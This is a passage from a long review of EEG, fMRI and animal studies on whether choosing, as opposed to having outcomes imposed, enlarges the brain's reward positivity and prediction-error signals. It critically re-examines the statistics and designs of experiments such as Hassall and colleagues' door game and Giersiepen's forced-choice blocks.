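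The two movements weren't quite alike, though. In the choice game players steered a cursor to a target and clicked, while in the no-choice game they pressed one large key. A stricter comparison would have had players move the cursor to a door the computer picked, so that they made the same movement as in the choice game without choosing.

Removing the doors also made little difference. Hassall and colleagues had reasoned that the doors might act as cues, creating an expectation that the arrow then met or failed to meet. But two identical doors with even odds carry no information about the result, and players could still tell from the small cross when an arrow was coming. Removing the doors therefore changed the appearance of a choice more than it changed what players could predict.

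The P300, the later wave that is sensitive to an event's importance, was also larger in the choice game than in the others. The game accounted for 70 per cent of the comparable variation in the P300, far more than in the reward positivity. The P300 didn't differ reliably between wins and losses, so it probably didn't create the win–loss difference directly. Choosing therefore changed more than a learning signal, as one would expect if people were simply more motivated when they chose.

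### Whether the signal disappeared

In their abstract, Hassall and colleagues describe the reward positivity as "greatly reduced or absent" in the three altered games. "Absent" is based on the no-cue game, where the reward positivity was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.059). The difference was significant in the no-choice and no-response games (p = 0.046 in both). By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which means that data at least this far from zero would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if the true average were zero.

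With 24 participants, d has to reach about 0.42 to be significant. It was 0.40 in the no-cue game and 0.43 in the other two altered games, so the threshold separates nearly identical results. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average signal, in units of d, runs from about 0.01 to 0.86 in the no-choice game and from about −0.02 to 0.83 in the no-cue game. Both intervals include a signal close to zero and a fairly large one. The data therefore give almost as much reason to call the signal present without cues as without choice.

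Such a split would also be unsurprising if the true effect were the same in all three games. With a true d of 0.4, an experiment with 24 people reaches significance slightly less than half the time, so two significant results out of three is about what one should expect. Hassall and colleagues point out that the effect sizes were comparable, and they treat the three games as alike in their discussion. The data support a large drop in the signal when people stop choosing and no detectable drop after that. They don't show that the signal ever reached zero. Showing that would have required many more participants and a test of whether the remaining signal was too small to matter.

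### A game with nothing to learn

The way outcomes were assigned is a more serious problem for the 2019 conclusion. A random half of the 240 trials were wins, whichever door opened, so the students received 120 × $0.14 − 120 × $0.07 = $8.40 regardless of what they did.

An average trial was worth (14 − 7)/2 = 3.5 cents, whether the player chose the left door, chose the right door, watched the computer or stared at a cross. A win was 10.5 cents better than this average and a loss was 10.5 cents worse. A player with accurate expectations therefore had the same prediction errors in every game, and a "volitional RL agent" could not learn to choose a better door because the two were equally good.

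The brain response could still be related to learning, since a learning rule runs whether or not there is anything to learn. But because the outcomes were random, each door was worth the same as the game as a whole, so the experiment can't test whether the prediction errors concern actions.

The best reply for Hassall and colleagues is that people may try to learn even when there is nothing to learn. Players didn't know that the outcomes were random. They had been told that one door led to a win and the other to a loss, so they had a reason to look for a pattern, for example that the left door tends to win after the right one has.

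Sixty trials would hardly have been enough for them to drop this belief. If a player opens each door 30 times and both win half the time, chance alone will often produce a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points between the doors' winning rates, and occasionally one of more than 25. The learner from the earlier example, with its fixed learning rate of 0.3, is even worse at detecting that the doors are equally good, because it keeps giving weight to the latest results. Its estimate for each door will typically be about 0.2 above or below the true 0.5, however long it plays, so one door will nearly always look better, and which one does will keep changing.

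Even real control can be hard to detect. Stewardson and Sambrook gave people two keys, one that produced the better result 60 per cent of the time and one that did so 40 per cent of the time. They told participants that one key was better and that they could find it by trial and error, but excluded 11 of the 64 for not choosing it significantly more often. If some people miss a difference of 20 percentage points when they know one key is better, players in a random game are unlikely to conclude that no difference exists.

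Earlier results also affect brain responses in random games. In *Feedback-related potentials in a gambling task with randomised reward*, Mushtaq, Puente Guillen and colleagues (2015) had people choose 416 times between a risky option with 5 to 9 points at stake and a safe one with 1 to 4. Wins and losses were fully random, yet a win on the previous trial influenced the brain's response to the current result. People's brains apparently carried something over between trials, but this need not have been the value of an action. In *Randomised prior feedback modulates neural signals of outcome monitoring*, Mushtaq, Wilkie and colleagues (2016) discuss such effects in terms of short-term expectations, which a person could also form about the game as a whole.

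The experiment by Mühlberger and colleagues supports the reply more directly. Their pictures were random throughout, yet the signal grew when the women thought there was a rule to learn. If believing that learning is possible can increase the signal in a random game, it may have done so in the door game too.

This defence succeeds, but it changes the claim. The 2019 result is then evidence that the reward positivity is larger when people think they might learn something from their choices. Selecting a door may matter only because it encourages that belief.

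The same instruction makes this harder to settle, because Hassall and colleagues repeated it before the no-choice and no-response games. Anyone who believed it could tell from a single arrow what was behind both doors, since if the left door lost, the right one would have won. Players who only watched therefore learned as much about the doors as players who chose. But watchers had no opportunity to use this information, so the experiment removed the choice and the usefulness of the feedback at the same time. They also couldn't know whether an opportunity would come later, because the detailed instructions for each game came only just before it.

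The players' own choices could have provided better evidence. A player learning action values in a random game should return to a door somewhat more often after it has won than after it has lost. If a larger brain response to a win made the player more likely to return to the same door, the response would look much more like a signal that updates action values. Hassall and colleagues analysed only the brain responses, so they had no behavioural evidence to support the word "trying" in their conclusion.

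### Why the studies disagree about what remains

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. To be significant, an observed effect needs a d of about 0.58 with 14 participants, 0.42 with 24 and 0.30 with 45. If the signal that remains without choice has a true d of around 0.4, small experiments will sometimes detect it and sometimes miss it. One team will then report that the signal was reduced and another that it was absent, although their data may be similar.

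Hassall and colleagues suggest a psychological reason why the signal may have fallen further in the 2019 games than in earlier experiments without choice. In the earlier experiments, people often still did something to set off a random event, such as spinning a roulette wheel. Some of them may have felt that they influenced the result, as gamblers under an illusion of control do, and this feeling could have preserved part of the signal. In the 2019 games, players knew that the computer would pick, and on every trial they watched the cursor move to a door without them, so they had little reason to feel that they influenced the result.

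This would explain why taking away the movement as well as the choice reduced the signal further in Yeung and colleagues' experiment but not in the door games. If a key press strengthens the signal only by making people feel responsible, it should do so when they can believe the press had an effect, but not when they can see that it didn't. The computer also made the choice in Martin and Potts's passive blocks, where Hassall and colleagues describe the signal as gone.

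But Hassall and colleagues offer this as speculation, and they report no ratings of how much control players felt in each game. The results of Mühlberger and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with it. They told participants that the pictures in one block would be random, which made the lack of control about as clear as a moving cursor does, yet a reward positivity remained. Perhaps the women didn't quite believe it, since they were still clicking. That explanation is harder to apply to the people who watched digits for Donkers and colleagues, because they had nothing to click. The follow-up study still found a response that distinguished missed gains from escaped losses.

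The pictures themselves may have produced part of the remainder. A photograph of a man and a photograph of rocks would evoke different brain responses even if neither were a reward. Subtracting one response from the other would leave that difference in, whether or not people felt in control. The door game has a milder version of the same problem, because a win was always a green arrow pointing up and a loss a red arrow pointing down. If the brain responds slightly differently to the two arrows, every game would show a small win–loss difference of about the same size. The three altered games fit this pattern rather well, with effect sizes between 0.40 and 0.43. Reversing the colours and directions for half the players would have removed the problem.

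Earlier researchers also used a different measure. They concentrated on the negative wave after bad news, which unexpected events of any kind can enlarge, whereas Hassall and colleagues measured the difference between the responses to wins and losses. Kaiser and colleagues report that agency mainly strengthened the response to negative feedback in Martin and Potts's study and the response to positive feedback in Mühlberger and colleagues' study. They cite the 2019 experiment as one where both responses changed by a similar amount. They probably mean the P300, for which Hassall and colleagues did report wins and losses separately.

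Stewardson and Sambrook propose that the response that remains without choice may reflect motivational salience, or how much an event matters, rather than a prediction error. The two are hard to distinguish using money alone, because receiving money is both the good outcome and the salient one. With an unpleasant noise, silence is the good outcome but the noise is the salient one.

Suppose that the value of an outcome contributes 4 microvolts to the difference between good and bad outcomes and that salience contributes 1. The difference is then 4 + 1 = 5 microvolts with money, where the two contributions add, and 4 − 1 = 3 with noise, where they oppose each other. If taking away people's agency removes only the value contribution, the difference falls to 1 with money and −1 with noise. A response that changes sign between money and noise in passive tasks, but not in active ones, would therefore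 suggest that the passive response reflects salience.

Stewardson and Sambrook found roughly this pattern in earlier experiments. The difference changed sign in four studies that gave passive participants shocks, noise bursts or bitter tastes, but kept its sign in two studies that used pain and gave participants an active task. To compare the conditions in the same people, they tested 45 participants, who chose between the two keys in one condition and only watched symbols appear in the other. The symbols signalled a win of 2 pence or no win in some blocks, and a burst of white noise or silence in others. To make sure passive participants were watching, the researchers occasionally asked which symbol had just appeared and fined people 10 pence for a wrong answer.

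They concluded that the prediction error is the main source of the response when people act, and that a weaker, slightly earlier salience component may be present whether or not people act. Because one key really was better, their result also suggests that the effect of agency isn't limited to games with random outcomes. However, their passive condition removed the key press, the choice and the chance to learn all at once, so it can't show which of these mattered.

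If they are right about salience, the small signals in the altered door games could be entirely a reaction to receiving money rather than a prediction error. Hassall and colleagues' data don't distinguish between these explanations, because a win in their games was both the better outcome and the larger sum.

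## EEG experiments that separate choosing from the usefulness of feedback

The door game removed the players' choice and the usefulness of the feedback at the same time. Separating the two requires trials in which the computer chooses but the result still helps the participant later.

In *My choice, my actions*, Giersiepen, Schütz-Bosbach and Kaiser (2024) included such trials in an EEG experiment. Their 37 participants had to learn which of two items was better. The better one won money 75 per cent of the time and lost money otherwise. In free blocks, participants chose an item on every trial. In useful forced blocks, the computer chose at first and participants chose at the end, so remembering the earlier results was useful. In useless forced blocks, the computer chose every item. Participants responded with the right index finger within about a second in every block, so the movements were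 better matched across blocks than in the door game.

The researchers measured two other brain responses besides the reward positivity. Midfrontal theta is a rhythm of about 4 to 8 cycles a second over the front and middle of the scalp, and it grows stronger when an outcome calls for closer monitoring. The N100 is a negative wave that peaks about a tenth of a second after something appears and reflects early sensory processing. Giersiepen (2025), in *Control and Consequence*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, gives these average differences between the blocks:

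| Measure | Free minus useful forced | Free minus useless forced | Useful forced minus useless forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta power | 0.72 dB | 0.86 dB | 0.14 dB |
| N100 | −0.33 µV | −0.32 µV | 0.01 µV |
| Reward positivity | 0.43 µV | 0.34 µV | −0.09 µV |

Choosing changed all three responses, but making the feedback useful had no detectable effect on any of them. All the differences in the first two columns are statistically significant, and none in the third is. A rise of 0.72 decibels means about 18 per cent more power. The N100 is a negative wave, so a negative difference means a larger response.

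A non-significant difference might mean that the experiment was too small, so Giersiepen also reports Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are with and without a difference. For the reward positivity, the data were about five times as likely if usefulness made no difference than if it did. For theta, they were less than twice as likely, and usefulness could still plausibly increase theta by up to about 0.3 decibels, which is less than half the effect of choosing.

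The reward positivity averaged 0.39 microvolts after free choices, −0.04 in useful forced blocks and 0.05 in useless ones. In their abstract, Giersiepen and her co-authors write that it was present only after free choice. This slightly overstates the result, for much the same reason as "absent" did in the 2019 paper. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 0.16 microvolts in useful forced blocks and 0.26 in useless ones, so a signal of up to about two thirds of the free-choice average could have remained. The evidence that the reward positivity depended on block type at all is also mixed, and much weaker than the evidence for the theta result. The overall test gave p = 0.013, but its Bayes factor slightly favoured no dependence.

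### Learning without the signal

In the useful forced blocks, people learned which item was better about as well as they did in the free blocks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reward positivity updates action values. If an item with a value of 0.5 wins, the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whoever picked the item, and the learner needs that error to choose well at the end of the block. If the reward positivity were the prediction error, it should have been clearly visible in these blocks. A learner that updated only after its own choices would have had no such error, but it would also have learned nothing before the final choices and picked at random.

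A defender of the 2019 interpretation could reply that the learning task was too easy. Giersiepen notes that participants typically knew the better item after a quarter of the trials in a block, so slower learning might have gone unnoticed. For example, if two items win 75 and 25 per cent of the time and both start with a value of 0.5, a learner with a learning rate of 0.3 will on average value them at 0.74 and 0.26 after ten results for each. With a learning rate of 0.1, the values will be 0.66 and 0.34. Both learners will usually pick the better item despite their different learning rates. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* did find higher learning rates for free choices than for instructed ones.

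This reply works only if the reward positivity reflects the size of the update, α(r − Q), and not the prediction error itself, r − Q, because a lower learning rate (α) shrinks the update but doesn't make a result less surprising. If the signal does follow the update, a learning rate one third as large would leave a reward positivity of 0.13 microvolts on forced trials, which the data can't rule out.

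Alternatively, people may have learned from the forced trials through Pavlovian conditioning, associating a certain picture with a win and using this knowledge when they later got to choose. The reward positivity would then be involved only in learning about actions. Röhlinger and colleagues' proposed division between a striatal system for actions and a memory system for stimuli would allow for this. Researchers could test this explanation by making the reward depend on which key people press rather than which picture they take, so that learning about the pictures wouldn't help.

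Feedback was also more useful in free blocks than in useful forced blocks. In a free block, a result can inform the next choice and all those after it. In a useful forced block, it can only inform the free choices at the end. If a block had 40 trials and only the last 10 were free, the fifth result could help with 35 later choices in a free block but only 10 in a forced one. The brain might respond less to information that it can't use for a while. But feedback that can help with ten choices is still more useful than feedback that can't help with any, so one would expect at least a small difference between useful and useless forced blocks.

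Giersiepen also examined the readiness potential, a slow negative wave that builds up before a movement. It is usually larger when people initiate a movement themselves than when an external cue prompts them. Here it was smaller before free choices than before either kind of forced choice. Giersiepen suggests that this was because the pictures cued the movement in every block, while free choices also involved making a decision. If being volitional includes having no external trigger, as in Haggard's list of features, the free choices in this experiment were hardly more volitional than the forced ones, because participants chose the item but not when to act.

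### Watching another person choose

Observational learning allows a similar comparison, because a person who sees somebody else open a door and win learns as much about that door as the person who opened it. Bellebaum, Kobza and colleagues (2010, *It was not MY fault*) and Weismüller and colleagues (2019) compared people who learned from their own choices with people who learned by observation. According to Giersiepen's summary of this research, brain responses to feedback were stronger when people chose for themselves, even though both groups could learn from the feedback.

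A Q-learner would treat the two situations alike, so the weaker response to observed outcomes is also evidence against the idea that the signal carries every prediction error about an action. The weaker response is consistent with a signal that carries only the errors that follow one's own choices, but observers would then need some other way to learn.

However, observation is a less controlled comparison than a forced choice. Different people acted and observed in these experiments, so differences between the groups may account for part of the result. Onlookers also can't choose what to find out. A player who suspects that the left door is better can open it again at once, while an onlooker with the same suspicion has to wait for the other person to try it. The same wins and losses can therefore be more useful to the player, who chose what to test. A yoked design, which gives the onlooker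 exactly the outcomes that a player produced, wouldn't remove this difference, because the two may still want to know different things.

### Choosing wrongly and moving badly

Researchers can also leave the choice free on every trial and vary whether a bad result reflects a bad choice. A darts player who misses a high-scoring segment may have picked the wrong target or may have thrown badly. If the throw was at fault, the player has little reason to value the target less. Suppose the player values the target at 0.4 and scores nothing. The prediction error is −0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.3 the value would fall to 0.28. A player who blames the throw should leave it at 0.4. A brain response that updates the value of choices should therefore be weaker after bad throws than after bad choices.

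Mushtaq, McDougle and colleagues tested this prediction in *Distinct Neural Signatures of Outcome Monitoring After Selection and Execution Errors*. In each of 400 trials, people slid a pen across a tablet, without seeing their hand, to hit one of three circles on a screen. The circle turned green for a reward, red for a hit without a reward, and yellow for a miss. All three circles gave a reward 40 per cent of the time, but most of one circle's failures were misses, while most of another's were unrewarded hits. To get these proportions, the program altered the displayed position of the hand on almost half the trials. In a survey afterwards, people tended to agree that their own poor reaching caused the misses.

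The 29 people in the analysis behaved as if they could learn little about a circle from a miss. They switched to another circle after 66 per cent of unrewarded hits but 42 per cent of misses. They also preferred the circle that failed mostly through misses, choosing it 39 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for the one that failed mostly through unrewarded hits.

Mushtaq and colleagues expected reward to make a smaller difference to the brain response after misses, but it made a larger one. The response was therefore strongest after the outcomes that changed people's choices least. Part of the increase could be a reaction to seeing the cursor land outside the circle, but a signal dedicated to updating the value of choices should still have been weaker after misses.

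Unrewarded hits gave more support to the learning theory. People whose brain responses differed more between unrewarded hits and rewards also tended to be more likely to switch circles after an unrewarded hit than after a reward. The correlation was about −0.48, or −0.39 without one extreme participant, and is negative only because of the direction of subtraction. There was no such correlation for misses. The door game lacked this kind of evidence, but the correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show that a large response on one trial made the same person switch on the next.

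Mushtaq and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people feel more agency over misses because they think they can correct them by moving more accurately. If so, feeling in control would go with a larger brain response, as in the door game, but with less updating of the value of the choice, whereas the 2019 interpretation links a larger response to more updating. People may still learn from a miss how to move more accurately. But Mushtaq and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the brain response and how much people corrected their aim, so this explanation also lacks direct support.

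Activity in the striatum fits value-learning theory better than the scalp response does. In *Neural Signatures of Prediction Errors in a Decision-Making Task*, McDougle, Butcher and colleagues (2019) found that striatal prediction errors were weaker after failures of movement than after failures of selection, and that people devalued their choices less after failures of movement. In an earlier behavioural experiment that Mushtaq and colleagues describe, people gave less weight to unrewarded trials when they chose by reaching, and could blame the reach, than when they chose by pressing a button. Behaviour and striatal activity therefore show the same pattern, while the scalp response shows the opposite. This makes it risky to treat the reward positivity, which is measured at the scalp, as a direct measure of the striatal prediction error.

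### Asking for the result

A person's action can also affect only the delivery of feedback. Mochida, Iwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Self-initiated feedback enhances reward positivity during motor learning*, had 32 young adults stand on a force plate and shift their weight towards a target on a screen. Participants couldn't see how far they had leaned until an arrow appeared, coloured blue for a small error, yellow for a moderate one and red for a large one. In one condition, they pressed a button to bring up the arrow, and in the other, the experimenter decided when it appeared.

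The reward positivity, measured here as the response to blue minus the response to red, was 8.4 microvolts when people pressed the button and 6.5 when they didn't. The button couldn't affect the result, because the leaning was already over. In both conditions, the feedback was equally useful and participants had real control over their errors. Pressing the button only gave them control over when they found out the result.

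This seems to contradict the result of the door game, where pressing the spacebar made no visible difference. One explanation is that participants who pressed the button knew exactly when to expect the feedback, since the arrow always followed half a second later. When the experimenter decided, participants didn't know how long they would wait. In the door game, people who only watched had some warning even without a key press, because they could see the cursor move to a door before the arrow appeared. Adding a countdown before the feedback when the experimenter decides would show whether timing is responsible. Mochida and colleagues did not ask participants how much agency they felt, and they mention attention as a possible explanation.

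People who requested their own feedback also performed better when tested without feedback the next day. Their errors were about 5.6 millimetres smaller at the practised distance and 5.1 millimetres smaller at a new one. But there was no reliable difference straight after training, and Mochida and colleagues advise caution about the results of single tests. They compared performance between separate groups but EEG responses within the same people, and did not test whether a larger reward positivity went with better learning.

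Related studies let some learners control when they get feedback and compare them with yoked learners. In *Effect of Self-Controlled Feedback on Motor Learning*, the learners with control did better on a later test. Learners with control can ask for feedback when they are unsure, so they may get more information from the same number of results. This can't explain the advantage in Mochida and colleagues' experiment, because everyone there received feedback on every training trial.

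### Wins, losses or both

Researchers disagree about whether choosing strengthens the brain's response to good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. According to Kaiser and colleagues, agency mainly affected responses to negative feedback in one of the older experiments and responses to positive feedback in another. Findings on theta also differ. In a 2023 experiment with 30 people by Giersiepen and the same co-authors, free choice increased theta about equally after gains and losses. Giersiepen cites the observational studies as showing the same pattern. The 2024 experiment found a larger increase after losses, as did an earlier gambling experiment that Giersiepen cites.

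Giersiepen, Schütz-Bosbach and Kaiser (2024) present their two experiments together in a conference abstract, *Sense of agency increases the neurophysiological impact of positive and negative action outcomes*. The one with 37 people is the experiment in the journal article, so it isn't a replication. In the thesis, Giersiepen suggests that the 2023 experiment was too small to detect the difference between gains and losses, and points out that its averages differed in the same direction. Sample size alone is a doubtful explanation, because an effect as consistent as the one in the 2024 experiment would reach significance with 30 people more than nine times in ten. More likely, the true effect is smaller than the 2024 estimate, or something else differed between the experiments.

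Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In the 2024 experiment, the average voltage in the reward-positivity window was 0.41 microvolts higher after free choices than in useful forced blocks, and the gap between wins and losses was 0.43 microvolts larger. The response to wins was therefore about 0.63 microvolts higher (0.41 + 0.43/2), and the response to losses about 0.20 microvolts higher (0.41 − 0.43/2). The same calculation works for theta, where the extra increase after losses was about 0.57 decibels.

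| Increase from useful forced to free choice | After wins | After losses |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage in the reward-positivity window | 0.63 µV | 0.20 µV |
| Theta power | 0.44 dB | 1.01 dB |

Choosing increased both the voltage and theta after wins and losses, but it increased the voltage more after wins and theta more after losses. A researcher who used only one of these measures would therefore reach a different conclusion about which response choice strengthens more, depending on the measure.

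Choosing raised the estimated voltage after both wins and losses. If choosing only amplified prediction errors, the voltage should have risen after wins and fallen after losses. Most of the change was a general increase of 0.41 microvolts, with an additional shift of about 0.2 microvolts upward after wins and downward after losses. The general increase did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad, so it looks more like greater attention to the feedback than a larger prediction error.

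Whether an experiment offers gains or threatens losses probably matters too. In Proudfit's version of the door game, breaking even evoked the response to a loss even when it was the best available result. Stewardson and Sambrook's comparison of money with unpleasant noise raises another problem. If choosing makes important events more striking, whether they are good or bad, it would mostly strengthen the response to the good outcome when there is money to win and to the bad outcome when there is noise to avoid. Two laboratories could then find opposite effects of choice even though the same process was at work in both.

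### Interest, attention and the value of choosing

The general increase could again mean that people simply care more when they choose. Yeung and colleagues found that the drop in the brain response when people had no choice was related to how involved they felt. In the 2019 experiment, choosing had a larger effect on the P300 than on the reward positivity. Giersiepen's results also fit this explanation fairly well. The N100 was larger after free choices but did not differ reliably between wins and losses, so people seem to have attended more closely to the feedback before their brains distinguished wins from losses.

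People's brain responses hardly changed when the results of the computer's picks became useful, even though they learned from the feedback and rated their control higher in useful forced blocks than in useless ones. This makes one version of the explanation look less plausible. If people had lost interest in the computer's picks because they couldn't use the results, their interest should have returned once they could. The ratings are also a problem for Ashby and colleagues' theory that the sense of agency sets the size of the dopamine response. Ratings fell from free to useful forced blocks and again from useful to useless forced blocks, but brain responses fell clearly only between free and useful forced blocks.

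Giersiepen concludes that choosing is rewarding in itself and may make the outcomes of one's choices more valuable. A fixed bonus for choosing would not affect the reward positivity, which depends on the difference between wins and losses. If a win is worth 10 to a player and a loss −10, adding 2 to both because the player enjoyed choosing gives 12 and −8, and the difference is still 20. To change the reward positivity, choosing has to multiply the outcomes, for instance to 15 and −15, so that winning feels better and losing feels worse. This explanation concerns how much people care about the results of their choices and doesn't require any learning.

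However, reward positivity and motivation don't always change together. In Mochida and colleagues' experiment, requesting feedback increased the reward positivity but had no reliable effect on the P300 or on a questionnaire about interest, competence and effort. Participants answered the questionnaire after the training, so it could easily have missed brief changes in attention. Still, the result suggests that boredom doesn't always fully explain a smaller reward positivity.

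*Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* suggests that having no choice may also reduce people's concentration, and may frustrate them when the computer picks something they wouldn't have picked. Frustration is a particular concern in Giersiepen's forced blocks, because people who have worked out which item is better will dislike having to take the other one. Researchers could check this by asking people on each forced trial which item they would have chosen. If frustration shrinks the reward positivity, the signal should recover when the computer picks the item they wanted. If it stays small on those trials too, the lack of choice itself becomes a more likely cause.

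## Brain imaging and animal studies of chosen and imposed rewards

EEG can barely detect activity in the structures that matter most in Holroyd and Coles's theory, such as the striatum, which lies several centimetres beneath the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can detect activity there by measuring changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in the activity of nearby neurons. It locates these changes to within a few millimetres, but the blood takes several seconds to respond, so fMRI can't separate a brain response at 250 milliseconds from one at 400.

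To look for prediction errors in the brain, researchers use a learning model to calculate an error for every outcome in each participant's trials. They then search for brain regions where the fMRI signal rises and falls with those errors. This correlation doesn't show that the region computes the error or that any learning depends on that activity.

### Juice with and without a choice

In *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning* (2004), O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues used this method to look for the critic and the actor separately. On reward trials, people in the scanner chose between two abstract pictures. One brought fruit juice 60 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. On neutral trials, two different pictures brought a tasteless liquid with the same odds. People swallow both liquids, so comparing the two kinds of trial removes most of the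 brain activity that comes from having something in the mouth.

In a second, yoked task, the computer picked the picture and participants only indicated which one it had picked. They could still predict the juice but had no action to select. As in the earlier example with two doors, the critic still gets prediction errors, but the actor has nothing to update. A brain region that works as a critic should therefore show prediction errors in both tasks, and one that works as an actor should show them mainly when people choose.

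The striatum divided roughly along these lines. In its ventral (lower) part, activity followed the prediction errors in both tasks. In the anterior caudate nucleus, which is in the dorsal (upper) part, activity followed them when people chose. When the computer chose, O'Doherty and colleagues found no significant signal there, even at a fairly lenient threshold. They also compared the two tasks directly and found a reliably stronger signal in the left caudate when people chose. This comparison is important because one result can pass the threshold and another miss it when the two hardly differ, as in the 2019 door games.

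O'Doherty and colleagues concluded that the ventral striatum corresponds to the critic and the dorsal striatum to the actor. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine's role in defence, also links the critic to the ventral striatum, but calls the actor's assignment to the dorsal striatum tentative.

Participants responded on every trial in both tasks, so movement alone can't explain the result in the caudate. But the yoked task, like the door game, removed both choice and the usefulness of feedback, because participants could never use what they saw to make a choice. They may also have learned less in the yoked task. When they chose, they took the better juice picture almost twice as often as the worse one. When the computer chose, the main sign of learning was that they came to respond faster on juice trials than on neutral ones, and this difference narrowly missed significance (p =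 0.054). Still, activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction errors in the yoked task too, which is very unlikely if they had been ignoring the juice.

### Errors about situations and errors about actions

The experiment says little about whether the caudate's errors concern action values. Participants picked the better picture 1.92 times for every time they picked the worse one, or on about 66 per cent of juice trials. Their overall chance of juice was therefore 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.3 ≈ 0.5. Once a learner's estimates have settled, its errors depend on whether it keeps a value for each picture or one value for the whole situation:

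| Outcome | Error relative to the picture's value | Error relative to a single state value |
|---|---|---|
| Better picture, juice | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Worse picture, juice | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Better picture, no juice | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Worse picture, no juice | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Over many trials, the two sets of errors have a correlation of about 0.96, so a brain region whose activity tracks one will nearly always appear to track the other.

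*Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* used a task designed to separate prediction errors about states from prediction errors about actions. Participants moved through a sequence of situations, some of which offered no choice, so a learner could make errors there about states but not about actions. The researchers took high-resolution scans to examine the small midbrain areas that supply dopamine, as well as the striatum.

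They found evidence for both kinds of error in these circuits, but no significant sign of action-value errors in the midbrain. A model with both kinds of error fitted people's choices about as well as a model with action-value errors alone, so the behavioural data couldn't distinguish the two models. The midbrain result is consistent with an actor-critic system, in which dopamine carries an error in the value of the situation and the striatum applies it to the action just taken. In that case, the signal would train actions, as Hassall and colleagues claim, but it wouldn't measure errors in action values. However, the midbrain is so small that failing to detect an effect there is only weak evidence that none exists.

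### Learning an action or performing it

A stronger caudate signal on chosen trials may not reflect learning. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2006) studied rats and also divided the striatum into two parts, but with different roles. The ventral part was critical for learning a skill, while the dorsal part was important for performing it but not for learning it. The paper therefore replaces the actor and critic with an actor and a "director". If the human caudate works like the rats' dorsal striatum, the choice in O'Doherty and colleagues' experiment may have engaged it because people had an action to carry out.

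Some of the conflict may come from treating the dorsal striatum as a single unit. *Safety out of control* associates the outer part of the dorsal striatum with habits and the inner part with goal-directed actions. Results from one part of a rat's dorsal striatum may therefore not apply to the front of the human caudate.

Algermissen, Swart and colleagues (2021), in *Striatal BOLD and midfrontal theta power express motivation for action*, give another reason to separate choice from action. They recorded EEG and fMRI at the same time while 36 people learned how to respond to eight coloured shapes. For each shape, the best response was to press the left button, press the right button or press neither. Some shapes offered a chance to win money and others a chance to avoid losing it. The best response brought the better result 80 per cent of the time, and any other response 20 per cent.

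Algermissen and colleagues expected striatal activity to differ between shapes that signaled a possible win and shapes that signaled a possible loss. Instead, it depended on whether people selected a button press. Pressing and not pressing were equally chosen, so the difference had to do with acting. Theta power over the middle of the scalp also rose and fell with striatal activity around the time of the response. This is some of the most direct evidence that a scalp signal and the striatum are related, but this theta occurs before the outcome, while the theta that Giersiepen measured occurs after it.

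*Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* found something similar in the caudate, which was active both before movements that could win money and before those that could prevent a loss. People also reacted faster and gripped harder when more was at stake, so the activity may reflect readiness to work for an outcome.

Preparing to choose probably doesn't explain all of the caudate signal in the juice experiment, because O'Doherty and colleagues looked for activity that followed the prediction errors, not just for more activity. But their model also included an error at the start of each trial, when people saw the pictures they could choose from. Pictures that signalled juice produced a more positive error than pictures that signalled a tasteless liquid, and they also gave people more reason to prepare a careful choice. Some of the caudate's apparent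 prediction error could therefore be preparation.

### Looking forward to a choice

People may also value the choice itself. Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, measured brain activity before participants made a choice. One cue signaled that they were about to choose, and another that they would have no choice. Participants liked the first cue more, and expecting to choose increased activity in several regions involved in emotion and motivation, particularly the ventral striatum.

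Temporal-difference learning shows why this suggests that choosing is rewarding. Suppose every trial pays 5 cents on average, choosing is worth another 1 cent to the player, and half of the trials offer a choice. Before the cue, the player should expect a value of 5.5 cents. A choice cue raises this to 6, a prediction error of 0.5, and a no-choice cue lowers it to 5, an error of −0.5. A critic in the ventral striatum should therefore respond more to the choice cue, even though both cues predict the same payment.

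An illusion of control could produce the same result. Players who believe they pick better than the computer will expect more money after a choice cue, and the extra activity may reflect that expectation. Leotti and Delgado's *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses* (2014) makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Participants either chose between two keys or accepted the computer's key, and could gain money on some trials and lose it on others. When they could gain, they again preferred the choice cue, and the ventral striatum was again more active after it. When they could lose, neither their ratings nor their brain activity differed on average between the cues. Players who believe they pick better than the computer should prefer to choose in both cases, because they would also expect to avoid more losses.

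Regret might cancel the appeal of choosing when the best possible outcome is avoiding a loss. The preference for choice on loss trials averaged zero but varied between people, and how much a person preferred having a choice was related to how strongly their brain responded to the prospect of one.

These results bear on Giersiepen's suggestion that choosing makes outcomes more valuable. This can explain a larger reward positivity only if choosing multiplies the value of outcomes and doesn't just add a fixed bonus. If choosing multiplied values by 1.1 and also added 1, an average gain trial worth 10 would be worth 12, while an average loss trial worth −10 would stay at −10. Choosing would then be attractive for gains and make no difference for losses. Leotti and Delgado found this pattern, although regret would also explain it.

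Behavioural evidence points more towards a fixed bonus than a multiplier. If choosing multiplied the value of a prize by 1.1, it would add 1 to a prize worth 10 and 2 to a prize worth 20, so people's preference for choosing should be stronger when there is more to win. In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, participants generally preferred options that gave them a free choice, but changing the overall expected reward did not alter this preference at the group level. However, the study could have missed a small multiplier.

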